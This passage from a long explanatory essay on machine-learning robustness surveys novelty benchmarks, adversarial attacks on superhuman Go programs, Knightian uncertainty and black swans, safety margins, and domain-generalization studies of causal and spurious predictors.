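The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% within the standard harness is harder to dismiss. Astra had to learn each private game while playing it, and it wrote compact notes on the objects, the rules and its plans. With the provider's harness, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Together, these results are good evidence that it can handle some kinds of novelty.

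Astra's scores may also reflect training on a wider family of similar games. ARC Prize suspects that this happened with the earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, given grids of numbers, used the benchmark's own code for turning numbers into colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. A developer could ask a model to invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers, train on the successful reasoning, and repeat the process until it had millions of examples. Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorising them, but a developer can still train on thousands of imitations. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the scores whether Astra's training included such games.

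Even without imitations, the games have much in common. ARC Prize notes that their rules are deterministic and their goals closed-ended, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games also allow exploration with little risk, because a bad move usually loses only a few points. The car that meets false lane markings at night can't safely learn what they mean by trial and error, because a mistake could send it into the barrier.

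Results from robotics suggest that the ability to adapt varies a lot between tasks. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test in which nine models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. The models had five practice runs per task and then faced changed rooms and lighting. All nine got full marks for finding their way round a warehouse, but none put any laundry into the washing machine. The software around the model matters here too. In a separate experiment with physical robot arms, better control software raised GPT-6 Astra's successes at standing bottles upright from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10.

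### Superhuman Go programs that lost to weak play

The best-known evidence against relying on scale comes from the board game Go. The strongest programs learn by playing enormous numbers of games against themselves, and play far better than any human. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent program that beat KataGo, a leading open-source program, by getting it to misjudge large groups of stones that form a ring. The opponent was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without computer help.

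Ring-shaped groups are legal, so they belong to any family that the rules of Go define. They hardly ever arose in training, probably because a program that plays only against itself gains little by creating them. As with CLIP, more data from the same source did not make up for a lack of variety.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new opponents against each defended program, as an attacker would.

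- KataGo's developer had added positions from the known attack to its training. The program then stopped losing to the original opponent, but a new one beat it in 91% of games at a moderate search setting, with a different kind of trick.
- In nine rounds of training, an attacker looked for weaknesses and the program learned to defend against them. The final program beat almost all earlier attackers. A fresh one, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, still won 81% of games. That fell to 4% when the program searched eight times as many positions per move, but the last attacker in the series won 42% even against a much deeper search.
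- The researchers replaced the network with one of a different design, in case the old design was to blame. The new program lost 78% of games to an attacker adapted to it.

The defences therefore made attacks harder and more expensive, but none of them stopped an attacker who could keep adapting.

Supporters of broad training can take some encouragement from Tseng and colleagues, who found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing and think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. The bottleneck was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so faster ways of generating varied attacks could change the result. Supporters can also argue that self-play in one game provides less varied data than a large language model is trained on.

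Sceptics argue that Go should have been an easy case, because the rules are fixed, an attacker has few possible moves, and the programs had far more skill than they needed. Yet even after training on many examples, the programs failed to learn a pattern that people can explain to a beginner. Tseng and colleagues expect open-ended tasks to be harder. Other critics go further and argue that no amount of data covers events that nobody has imagined, an argument that belongs to the fourth view.

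The two readings are compatible if we distinguish ordinary variation from an opponent's deliberate choices. Broader training data make gaps rarer in naturally arising situations, but an opponent who finds a gap can make it come up every time.

### What lies outside an undisclosed dataset

Supporters and critics also have trouble settling their disagreement. A critic can suggest that a model succeeded at a strange task because the training data included something similar, and a supporter can suggest that it failed because the data were not yet broad enough. Neither suggestion is easy to refute without knowing what the data contain.

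Release dates help a little in judging whether a task is outside a model's training family. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model can't have read about that particular challenge during training, but the game is a sequel, and the web has plenty of material about the original. Whether the sequel is outside the training family depends on which differences matter, and we can't tell that from a release date.

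If developers disclosed all their training data, researchers could search it for copies of a test item, but they would still have to decide what counts as similar. A snowy street in Chicago resembles one in Boston in most respects, but the two may differ in the one that determines whether a car can stop.

A broadly trained model may well drive better in Boston, but because no family is stated, the company that buys it lacks the limit that a Wasserstein ball would provide for checking the images from its cars.

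## Fourth view: prepare for events nobody can list

Stated families, causal graphs and broad training data all protect a system against events that somebody has recorded or imagined. A fourth group of researchers expects events that nobody can list in advance, and asks how to keep them from being ruinous.

The idea comes from economics. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. An insurer covering 100,000 houses against fire faces risk, because past fires give a good estimate of next year's losses. Someone who starts a company to sell a new kind of product faces uncertainty. Knight thought uncertainty explained why profit persists when perfect competition ought to eliminate it.

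Taleb concludes that if we can't estimate the probability of a black swan, we should limit how much it can hurt us. Suppose an investor keeps 90% of her savings in short-term government debt and puts 10% into speculative ventures. If every venture fails, she loses about 10% of her savings whatever the cause, and she doesn't need to forecast that cause.

### A closed world, and a larger closed world

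Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that machine learning largely ignores Knight's second category. They concentrate on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Its basic model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s and chooses an action a, then receives a reward and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). It looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

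$$G=R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2R_3+\dots$$

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards, and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In the usual set-up, P is the same in deployment as in training, so no new kinds of road user appear. Discounting also gives distant harm little weight. With γ = 0.99, a disaster with a reward of −10,000 a thousand steps from now lowers G by only 0.43.

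Another problem is that engineers train one policy and release many copies of it. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 0.1% chance of crashing on any day. An average of one car crashes per day, whether the cars fail independently or all together. If they fail independently, ten or more crash on the same day roughly once in nine million days. If they share a fault that one kind of weather triggers, all 1,000 crash on one day in a thousand. An objective that averages over separate episodes with a single car can't distinguish these cases.

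Researchers have relaxed many of these assumptions. For example, some models let the transition probabilities vary within a range. But someone has to specify that range, and Lehman and colleagues find the same weakness in nearly all such extensions.

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, does not avoid it. Engineers train an agent on many tasks so that it adapts well to new ones. Formally, the tasks come from one fixed distribution, much like the distribution over cities in the first view. Suppose a car has trained in some cities that allow a right turn at a red light and some that forbid it. In a new city, it can watch the other drivers, work out which rule applies, and do what it learned to do under that rule. Nothing in its training rewarded it for coping with a third kind of rule. The world is still closed, and the engineers now have to anticipate every kind of task instead of every situation.

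This argument shows that the training objective doesn't require a more general ability to learn, but an agent may acquire one anyway. In early 2025, Lehman and colleagues cited the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles as a test that language models had failed until recently. The best models now solve nearly all of them.

They also give an example in which generalising from experience is a mistake. An agent has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap. It then finds a new variety whose measurements resemble those of edible ones. A network trained on the old varieties may well classify it as food, but a sensible agent leaves it alone. If a meal is worth 1 and death −10,000, the agent shouldn't eat the mushroom when the chance of poison exceeds about one in 10,000, and nobody can be that confident about an unknown species from two measurements.

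An agent that recognises that the mushroom is new still has to know what to do about it. Refusing to act is a good response to a strange mushroom, but a car that stops dead on a motorway because it sees something strange may cause a pile-up.

### What evolution does differently

Lehman and colleagues call the usual approach "anticipate-and-train". Engineers collect problems, add others that they can imagine, train one policy on all of them and release it. The alternative is "diversify-and-filter", in which a process maintains many different solutions, lets events eliminate some of them, and keeps producing new variants of the rest. Their examples are science, market competition and, above all, biological evolution. They credit evolution's robustness to four features:

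- Selection favours lineages that persist, with no time limit after which failure stops counting.
- Organisms keep diversifying, so life as a whole makes many different bets about the future.
- Each species' adaptations create new situations for other species, which test their robustness.
- Evolution can change any part of an organism, including how it learns.

Proponents of this view point to zebra mussels, which reached the North American Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s. The mussels had not evolved there, yet they outcompeted native species and clogged water pipes.

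One objection is survivorship bias. We hear about the zebra mussel because it thrived, and not about species that died in the ballast tanks. A long record of survival can also be luck. Suppose a million lineages each face 20 crises, with a 50% chance of surviving each one. About one lineage will survive all 20, and its chance in the next crisis will still be 50%. If instead 10,000 of the million have a 90% chance each time, about 1,200 of those will survive, along with perhaps one of the others. So a long record is good evidence of robustness only if lineages differ in their ability to survive and the same traits help in the next crisis. Trilobites lasted more than 200 million years before better-adapted predators, such as early jawed fish, drove them into decline.

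Lehman and colleagues accept that selection removes unlucky lineages as well as poorly adapted ones. Much of their case concerns evolution as a whole, which they expect would survive even a nuclear war, but that kind of survival doesn't protect the passengers of a particular car. Evolution filters out failures through deaths, which a car company can accept only in simulation, where somebody has again had to decide what can happen. They don't recommend standard evolutionary algorithms either, since these mostly search for the best solution to a fixed problem. They have more hope for artificial life, in which simulated creatures compete and evolve, but they knew of no study that had tested whether such simulations produce robustness to unforeseen events.

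### When optimisation makes things worse

Their most worrying claim is that optimising against listed risks can increase exposure to unlisted ones. Their example is the American mortgage crisis of 2007, which they attribute partly to an assumption that defaults on high-risk loans could not become highly correlated.

A calculation shows how much this assumption matters. Take a pool of 100 loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and an investment that loses money only if more than 20 of them default. If defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 0.08%. Suppose instead that in one year out of 20 house prices collapse and half of the borrowers default, while in other years about 8% do. Each loan still has a 10% chance of default on average, but the chance of a loss is now about 5%, some 60 times as high. A bank that trusts the first figure will borrow heavily to buy more of these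 investments, so optimising for the risk it measured increases its exposure to a house-price collapse, which it did not measure.

The same could happen to a learned policy if some safeguard slightly reduces performance in the listed situations but protects against unlisted ones, and training is strong enough to remove it. The unlisted events must also do enough harm to outweigh what the policy gained. Suppose that no emergency in the recordings requires a gap of more than 20 metres to the car in front, and that shorter gaps save time. Training may then cut the gap from 40 metres to 20. If the car in front later hits a fallen bridge and stops instantly, 20 metres is too short to avoid a crash that a gap of 35 metres would have prevented.

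But if the recordings had included a few such crashes, training would have lengthened the gap and given some protection against other sudden stops too. Optimisation can therefore increase or reduce robustness. *Accuracy on the line* suggests that, at least in image classifiers, performance on familiar data and performance on shifted data often improve together. Lehman and colleagues support their claim with argument and the case from finance, without an experiment on learned policies, and say only that an agent "may" become more brittle.

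### Black swans in a world that stays the same

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, offer a rival account. They argue that black swans can arise even if the environment never changes, because people misjudge how likely events are and how much harm they do. Their model borrows from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people distort gains, losses and probabilities. Let R be the true reward for taking action a in state s, u(R) the reward that people perceive, and p the true probability of this state and action occurring. The pair is a black swan if

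$$R-u(R)<-C,\qquad 0<p<\varepsilon,\qquad\text{and people perceive } p \text{ as } 0$$

where C is a large constant and ε a small one. With C = 500 and ε = 0.01, for example, a loss of 1,000 that people perceive as a loss of 200 qualifies if it happens once in a thousand times and they think it never will.

Lee and colleagues illustrate distorted judgement with insurance. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 costs 10 on average, so a premium of 15 is a bad deal, though most people would pay it. If the premium in their example were 5 instead, insurance would be worth buying, but someone who thinks the loss is impossible would refuse it. Lee and colleagues prove that the kind of distortion they study never changes the best policy in problems with only one step or only two states. With three states and two steps, it can change the best policy even if people perceive every reward correctly.

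More experience does not necessarily help, because people interpret it through the same distortions. Lee and colleagues prove that an agent's estimates converge on the values of the world as people perceive it. Under certain conditions, the gap between these perceived values and the true ones can't shrink below a minimum, which grows with the size of the misjudgement and the probability of the black swans.

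Lee and colleagues' main historical example is the 2008 bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. They argue that in the final 72 hours only investors' perception of the bank changed. This is not a clean example of an unchanging environment, because a bank needs its lenders' confidence, and its actual situation gets worse when they withdraw their money. Lee and colleagues also prove that any black swan counts as one from an unchanging environment over a short enough interval, so the classification depends partly on the timescale.

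The two accounts recommend different remedies. If the problem is misperception, people should correct their estimates, and Lee and colleagues suggest doing so more often when black swans are more frequent or the distortion is larger. This would help a homeowner who has dismissed the risk of fire, but it would not have helped a hospital in 2019 prepare its sepsis alerts for a virus nobody had heard of. The model gives zero probability to any state that people have failed to perceive, but people cannot revise the probability of something they have never thought of.

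Both groups agree that planning for the worst case is not enough. Lee and colleagues point out that adding black swans to the set of possible cases makes worst-case methods so overcautious that they rule out all risky activities.

### Can every event have a probability?

Many economists and statisticians reject Knight's distinction. Lehman and colleagues quote Milton Friedman, who thought we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". Many Bayesians likewise think that someone who doesn't know a probability should choose one that reflects their beliefs, act on it, and update it as evidence arrives.

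*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) discusses this using two boxes of marbles. One box is certain to pay nothing. The other contains blue marbles whose payoffs are unknown. A Bayesian might assume that each blue marble is equally likely to pay −1, 0 or 1, so both boxes are worth zero on average and the choice doesn't matter. Someone averse to ambiguity takes the first box.

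The economist Daniel Ellsberg argued that no single set of probabilities can explain such caution. Suppose one box holds equal numbers of red and green marbles, and another holds them in unknown proportions. Many people prefer the first box when drawing red wins, which suggests that they put the chance of red in the second box below one half. But they also prefer the first box when drawing green wins, and the chances of red and green can't both be below one half. Their choices make sense if they judge each option by the worst of several sets of probabilities, as distributionally robust optimisation does.

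A Bayesian can answer that this describes a common mistake. Grau-Moya and colleagues also give the opposite view, that it isn't sensible to act confidently on an invented probability.

Worst-case caution also requires somebody to specify which probabilities are possible. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) includes a test with two slot machines whose chances of paying out may change at every step. The first machine's chance always lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The worst-case agent chooses the second machine because its lowest possible chance is higher. It keeps choosing that machine even if the first pays more often, because an adversary may be luring it into switching. The problem specification gives the agent both ranges from the start. The uncertainty is therefore about the probabilities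 of listed outcomes, which the first view can already handle.

Lehman and colleagues are more concerned with outcomes missing from the list. They quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who observed that nobody could have given a probability for the invention of the wheel without inventing it in the process. It seems reasonable for a Bayesian to reserve some probability, say 1%, for "something I haven't thought of", but choosing an action also requires estimating how well each option would turn out, and the phrase doesn't help with that. The Bayesian then needs precautions that work against many different surprises, much the same as those Taleb recommends.

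### Can anyone test for it?

The two-worlds argument shows that no policy can be robust to everything. Lehman and colleagues define robustness to Knightian uncertainty more modestly, as the capacity to succeed, or at least fail gracefully, in new situations nobody could foresee. They admit that measuring it seems paradoxical, since a tester who prepares a situation has foreseen it.

A partial solution is to have one group build the agent and another prepare the surprises, as DARPA, the American military research agency, did in a programme on novelty. In *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) propose games whose rules can change without warning. For example, a rook might start to move like a bishop in the middle of a chess game. They also propose a benchmark in which agents train on ordinary chess and then face variants of it. After training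 on those too, the agents have to play poker or backgammon, with perhaps five to ten demonstration games and no model of the rules.

Samothrakis and colleagues report no results from agents. A good score would be useful evidence that an agent can adapt to changes that game designers think of. But as with ARC-AGI-3, developers could train on imitations of the games, so such tests need a steady supply of new surprises.

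### Margins, retreats and variety

The practical advice is mostly old engineering, and part of it is to keep a safety margin. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an airliner that carries more fuel than the flight needs, which is slightly wasteful on a normal day but helps in many kinds of emergency. For a car, the easiest margin to add is often a lower speed. At 50 km/h, hard braking stops a car in about 14 metres on a dry road but may take 96 metres on ice. At 25 km/h, the distance on ice falls to 24 metres. The lower speed also helps with spilled oil, worn brakes and hazards nobody has listed, as long as the danger is failing to stop in time. Engineers have tried this in learning systems too. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite a system that slowed robots down when their predictions were uncertain.

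A system fails gracefully if its performance declines gradually and it can fall back on something safe. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) warns that modern systems can instead have "cliffs", where performance collapses with little warning. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained agents to be careful near such cliffs. They first trained several networks on the same tasks, so that the networks agreed on those tasks but tended to disagree on unfamiliar ones. They then trained a policy to act on the networks' combined outputs. When the networks disagreed, the policy became cautious if disagreement had led to low rewards in training and bold if it had led to high rewards. Their experiments confirmed that the method produces agents sensitive to ambiguity.

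However, the method needs some ambiguous situations in training, and it assumes that new ones will affect the networks similarly. The networks may also all give the same wrong answer. For example, several networks trained only in Phoenix could all direct a car in London to keep to the right.

Variety is meant to prevent such shared mistakes. If three systems each fail in 1% of situations, all three fail at once in one situation in a million when their failures are independent, but in one in a hundred when they have the same blind spot. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) therefore recommends combining different solutions and different safety strategies. *Evolutionary Mechanics* (2011) tested a related idea on simulated fleets of vehicles, evolving them on one set of scenarios and evaluating them on another. Some fleets were redundant, with vehicles that duplicated one another's abilities,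 while in others the abilities overlapped only partly. The redundant fleets often remained as robust as possible but sometimes did very badly. In a harder test both kinds got worse, but the fleets with partial overlap did substantially better than the redundant ones.

Researchers have also built quality-diversity algorithms, which look for many different good solutions instead of a single best one (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025, *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*). Lehman and colleagues suggest using such algorithms to find many policies that work in ordinary conditions, then discarding those that fail on unusual tests. Their proposal is closer to diversify-and-filter, but somebody still has to invent the tests.

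The remaining advice is to prefer actions that can be undone. A company can send new software to 1% of its cars, wait a month, and restore the old version if something goes wrong. It is harder to train the car itself to prefer reversible actions. Lehman and colleagues point out that some algorithms which maximise average reward avoid discounting by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, and an agent trained on that assumption has no incentive to keep its actions reversible.

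## Whether good scores and causal predictors carry over to new domains

Safety margins and fallbacks have drawbacks even when nothing goes wrong, so their value depends on how often ordinary methods fail in a new environment. Researchers study this by training models in some environments, which they usually call domains, and testing them in others. Their results bear on two claims. The first is that the model with the best score on familiar data will usually be the best elsewhere too. If so, engineers can pick the top scorer. The second is that predictors built on causes carry over better, which would mean engineers should accept a lower score on familiar data to be safer elsewhere.

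### DomainBed and accuracy on the line

By 2020 researchers had published many training methods designed for new domains, usually with experiments in which the new method beat ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz checked these claims in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), using a test suite called DomainBed. The suite tested 14 algorithms with the same procedure on seven image datasets, according to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026). One of the datasets, PACS, contains images of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A model is trained on three of the styles and tested on the fourth.

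Well-tuned ordinary training did about as well as any other method. On VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, it averaged 77.5% accuracy across the four possible test collections, against 75.9% for the best published competitor. On rotated handwritten digits it got 98.0%, against 97.2%. On one of the VLCS collections, however, the competitor did better, with 67.6% against 64.3%. The improvements reported in earlier papers came largely from inconsistent test procedures.

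Such improvements can easily arise by chance. Suppose that changing a method's settings randomly shifts its score in the test domain, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If a researcher tries 20 settings of a new method and compares the best score with a single run of ordinary training, the new method will on average appear about 1.9 points better, even if the two methods are equally good.

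Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked how closely accuracy on shifted data follows accuracy on familiar data across many different models. They found a strong correlation for variants of standard photograph collections, for satellite images and for wildlife pictures, and a weaker one in some other cases, such as tissue slides from different hospitals. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, restate the pattern as a condition on every model f:

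$$\Big|\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{familiar}}(f)\big)-a\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)\big)\Big|\le\varepsilon$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If a = 2 and ε = 0, a model with 84% accuracy on familiar data gets 69% on shifted data, and one with 97.7% gets 84%. Both lose accuracy, but their ranking stays the same. A negative a reverses the ranking, so with a = −2 the same models would get 31% and 16%.

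Many researchers took the positive linear relationship between models' accuracy in the training domain and in new domains as evidence that spurious correlations are uncommon in practice. If models relied heavily on shortcuts that help in the training domain and hurt elsewhere, the best models in the training domain should do worst elsewhere, and hardly anyone had observed this.

### Sixteen tests of causal predictors

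Tables of personal data suit a direct test of causal prediction better than photographs do because each column has a meaning, such as age or education. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) used 16 prediction tasks with such tables, covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

They consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner to sort the columns, or features. They classed a feature as causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it would be hard to argue that the target affects it. The arguably causal features include these, as well as features that both affect the target and are affected by it, and features whose influence on the target is plausible but uncertain. Anti-causal features are effects of the target.

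In the diabetes task, the domains are racial groups, and 4 of the 25 features are causal: education, sex, marital status and past smoking. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but it is only arguably causal because insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure is one of six anti-causal features.

Nastl and Hardt then trained many kinds of model, from collections of decision trees to neural networks, on each set of features, and tuned each kind for 50 trials. They chose among these models using only data from the training domains. The main experiments involved about 42,000 models.

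One study of 16 tasks reported that models using all the features were "without exception" more accurate than those using only causal features, both in the training domains and in new ones. In a few comparisons the difference was within the margin of error, but the models using only causal features were not more accurate in any task.

The causal models also did not generally have a smaller drop in accuracy in new domains, which a supporter of causal prediction might accept in return for lower accuracy in the original domain. In seven tasks, the models with all features had a significantly smaller drop. The causal models had the smaller drop only in predicting hospital deaths, where the causal model predicted the more common outcome in nearly every case.

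This last result points to a weakness in the comparison. The causal sets were often tiny (5 features out of 7,491 in the hospital-death task), and in seven tasks the causal models did little more than predict the majority outcome. The arguably causal sets are a fairer test because they contain much more information. In 15 tasks, the drop in accuracy for models using these sets was indistinguishable from that for models using all features, so leaving out the remaining features still did not improve stability.

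Five tasks had anti-causal features, and adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five. This is surprising because, in every one of these tasks, a model that used only the anti-causal features did about as well in its training domain as one that always gives the same answer. In two of them, it did extremely badly in the new domain.

Automatic methods did not improve the results of the causal approach. Nastl and Hardt tried invariant risk minimisation and four related methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains, and none did better than ordinary training with the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction, which tests every subset of variables, identified any causes in only one of six tasks. Another algorithm classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly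 a result.

Nastl and Hardt also tested 500 random sets of features for each task, to see whether some other selection would do better. Only a few significantly beat the full set, all in the task of predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. These sets all left out the column for the skill that the question tests. This exception doesn't support predicting from causal features, because the skill is one of the clearest causes in the whole study.

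One suggested explanation is that the domains are reweightings of one another, so the most accurate predictor in one is also the most accurate in the others. For example, two states might have different proportions of each kind of person, while people with the same recorded features have the same chance of a given outcome in both. A model close to the best possible predictor in its original domain would then gain little from leaving out features.

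### The reply: unstable causes

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied that the features chosen as causal were often unstable themselves. They looked at the income, public health insurance and voting tasks, where using all features had the largest advantage. Nastl and Hardt's plots showed how much each feature's relation to the target changed between domains. Many of the largest changes were in features Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal or arguably causal, such as birthplace and race in the income task and age in the insurance task. For many of the other features, the relation hardly changed.

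The theory predicts the opposite. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the classification was wrong or unmeasured variables were interfering. Birthplace, for instance, may stand in for the kinds of work that brought people to a region, which differ between regions. The theory's guarantee requires all the direct causes of the target, and survey data rarely include them all.

They also ran a simulation with a causal feature x and several other features r:

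$$y=ax+s\,b^{\top}r+\text{noise}$$

The models were trained with s = 1. The model that used all features performed better when s was also 1 in the test, but the model that used only x performed better when s was −1, which reversed the relation to r.

We can work out where the advantage changes hands. Take a single extra feature r, let a = b = 1, and let x, r and the noise be independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean squared errors in the test are

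$$\text{using } x \text{ only: } 1+s^2\qquad\qquad\text{using } x \text{ and } r\text{: } 1+(1-s)^2$$

The causal predictor, which leaves r out, has an error of 2 whether s is 1 or −1. The predictor that uses r has an error of 1 when s = 1 and 5 when s = −1. The two errors are equal at s = ½, so the causal predictor does better only if the relation to r loses more than half of its strength. If s can only be 1 or −1, the causal predictor has the lower expected error only when the chance of a reversal is above one in four.

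The simulation supports a narrower point than the paper draws from it. Anyone who read the equation as a causal mechanism would also count r as a cause of y, and the result would be the same. The result depends on which relations stay stable, and causal knowledge helps only as far as it identifies them. Machlanski and colleagues partly accept this, since they stress that a non-causal relation may be stable across all the domains in a particular study.

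In their reply to Nastl and Hardt, Machlanski and colleagues object that nobody tested the features for stability before classing them as causal. Nastl and Hardt had already said that their findings contradict only the assumption that data like theirs meet the theory's conditions, not the theory itself. The reply explains why that assumption failed but does not give engineers a better way to choose features. An engineer can test for stability across the training domains, but she needs to know whether the relation will hold in the next one.

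### Tests that never reverse the shortcut

Whether a shortcut looks harmful also depends on which domains a benchmark contains. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) cites a distinction from the OoDBench+ test suite between diversity shift, which is much like severe covariate shift, and correlation shift, in which spurious correlations from the training data change or reverse. A benchmark with only diversity shifts may not penalise a model for using shortcuts.

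*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford HAI, describes a model that researchers trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as a treatment after the diagnosis, and the model learned to use the tube as a clue.

A test at a second hospital can miss a model's reliance on a shortcut that a test on untreated patients would expose, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of the X-rays show a collapsed lung. One model uses the appearance of the lung and is right 85% of the time everywhere. Another detects only the tube used for treatment, which appears in 90% of the images with a collapsed lung and 5% of the others, so it is right 92.5% of the time at the original hospital. At a second hospital, where 80% of the images with a collapsed lung show a tube, it is right 87.5%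 of the time and still beats the first model. It falls behind only if that share drops below 75%. In an emergency department where doctors have not yet treated any collapsed lungs, none of those images would show a tube, and the model would be right 47.5% of the time.

A benchmark built from the first two hospitals would therefore rank the tube model first both at the hospital where it was trained and at the other one. Models' scores at the two hospitals would be positively correlated, even though the tube model would be useless for the patients who most need a diagnosis.

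To avoid this, the non-causal correlations have to reverse in the new domain or become weak enough relative to the noise, according to a 2024 workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. In the lung example, "weak enough" means a share below 75%. A 2025 follow-up by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and shows that the positive line disappears when these conditions hold. The researchers found that most of the leading datasets still have the positive line, and they call such datasets misspecified, meaning unsuitable for measuring robustness to spurious correlations.

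*Spawrious* (2023), which introduced a dataset with deliberately reversed correlations, had criticised particular benchmarks on similar grounds. In the satellite images of WILDS, a suite of ten datasets from real applications, the test images differ from the training images mainly in being several years newer. Two popular datasets with built-in shortcuts, Waterbirds and CelebA, have no unseen test domains.

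Researchers can test whether a method resists shortcuts by selecting datasets where better scores in one domain don't predict better scores in another, but datasets selected this way can't show how often shortcuts fail in practice. The older datasets can't show this either, because their creators used whichever hospitals, cameras and years they had data for.

Ordinary training can fail badly when researchers reverse a correlation that held in the training data. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that in extreme cases, models trained this way relied entirely on the spurious correlation and did worse than chance once it flipped. Specialised methods did significantly better only in these cases, and they still fell far short of a model trained on data without the spurious correlation.

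The advantage can also shrink as data accumulate. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) includes a test on coloured handwritten digits, in which colour is the misleading clue. With 500 training images, invariant risk minimisation was right 72% of the time on shifted data and ordinary training 69%, compared with 82% for a model given the images in grey. With 2,000 images the figures were 91%, 90% and 93%. The specialised method therefore recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the colour clue with 500 images, and ordinary training lost little with 2,000.

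The best method also differs between benchmarks with spurious correlations. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that methods which did well on Waterbirds tended to do badly on NICO++, a large set of photographs in varied contexts. The best method for one kind of shortcut may therefore be a poor choice for another, so an engineer who doesn't know which shortcuts her model uses has no clear basis for choosing a method.

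### Lines that slope the other way

Negative correlations also occur in datasets that nobody designed to produce them. Teney and colleagues (2023) examined a more diverse selection of models than earlier studies had, and found that some real datasets show patterns other than a strong positive correlation, including negative ones. The choice of models matters because those trained in similar ways tend to rely on similar features. They then differ mainly in how well they use those features, so a model that scores better in the original domain also scores better in the new one. A trade-off appears only if some of the models rely on different features.

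Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that a negative correlation can also arise when noisy data is combined with nuisance features, which have no bearing on the answer. To reproduce a wrong label in its training data, a model has to use some detail that sets that example apart, and that detail can be an irrelevant feature. This may cause few errors in familiar conditions, where such details rarely affect other examples, but many when the irrelevant features shift. More training data can then raise accuracy in familiar conditions while giving the model more wrong labels to memorise. The positive correlation between accuracy in familiar and new conditions can therefore break down even without a shortcut as obviously suspicious as a chest tube.

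### Searching for the patients behind the average

At the second hospital in the lung example, the tube model has the higher overall accuracy but misses every collapsed lung without a tube. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for groups like this in standard benchmarks with a method called OODSelect. They trained between about 700 and 4,200 models on each dataset's familiar domains, recorded which models got each example in the new domain right, and searched for a subset of S examples that solves

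$$\min_{s}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{familiar}},\,\mathrm{acc}^{\,s}_{\text{shifted}}\big)\qquad\text{with}\quad s_j\in\{0,1\},\quad \sum_j s_j=S$$

Here s_j is 1 if example j belongs to the subset, and the correlation is computed across models. Trying every subset would take far too long, so the method lets each s_j take values between 0 and 1 and improves them gradually. The researchers then measured the correlation on models not used in the search.

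The table gives the largest subset they found for each dataset in which the correlation was about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Task | Examples in the new domain | Subset with a reversed line | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | any abnormality or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | toxic comment or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | tumour or not | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
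| VLCS | kind of object | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | tumour or not | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | kind of wild animal | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | kind of object | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

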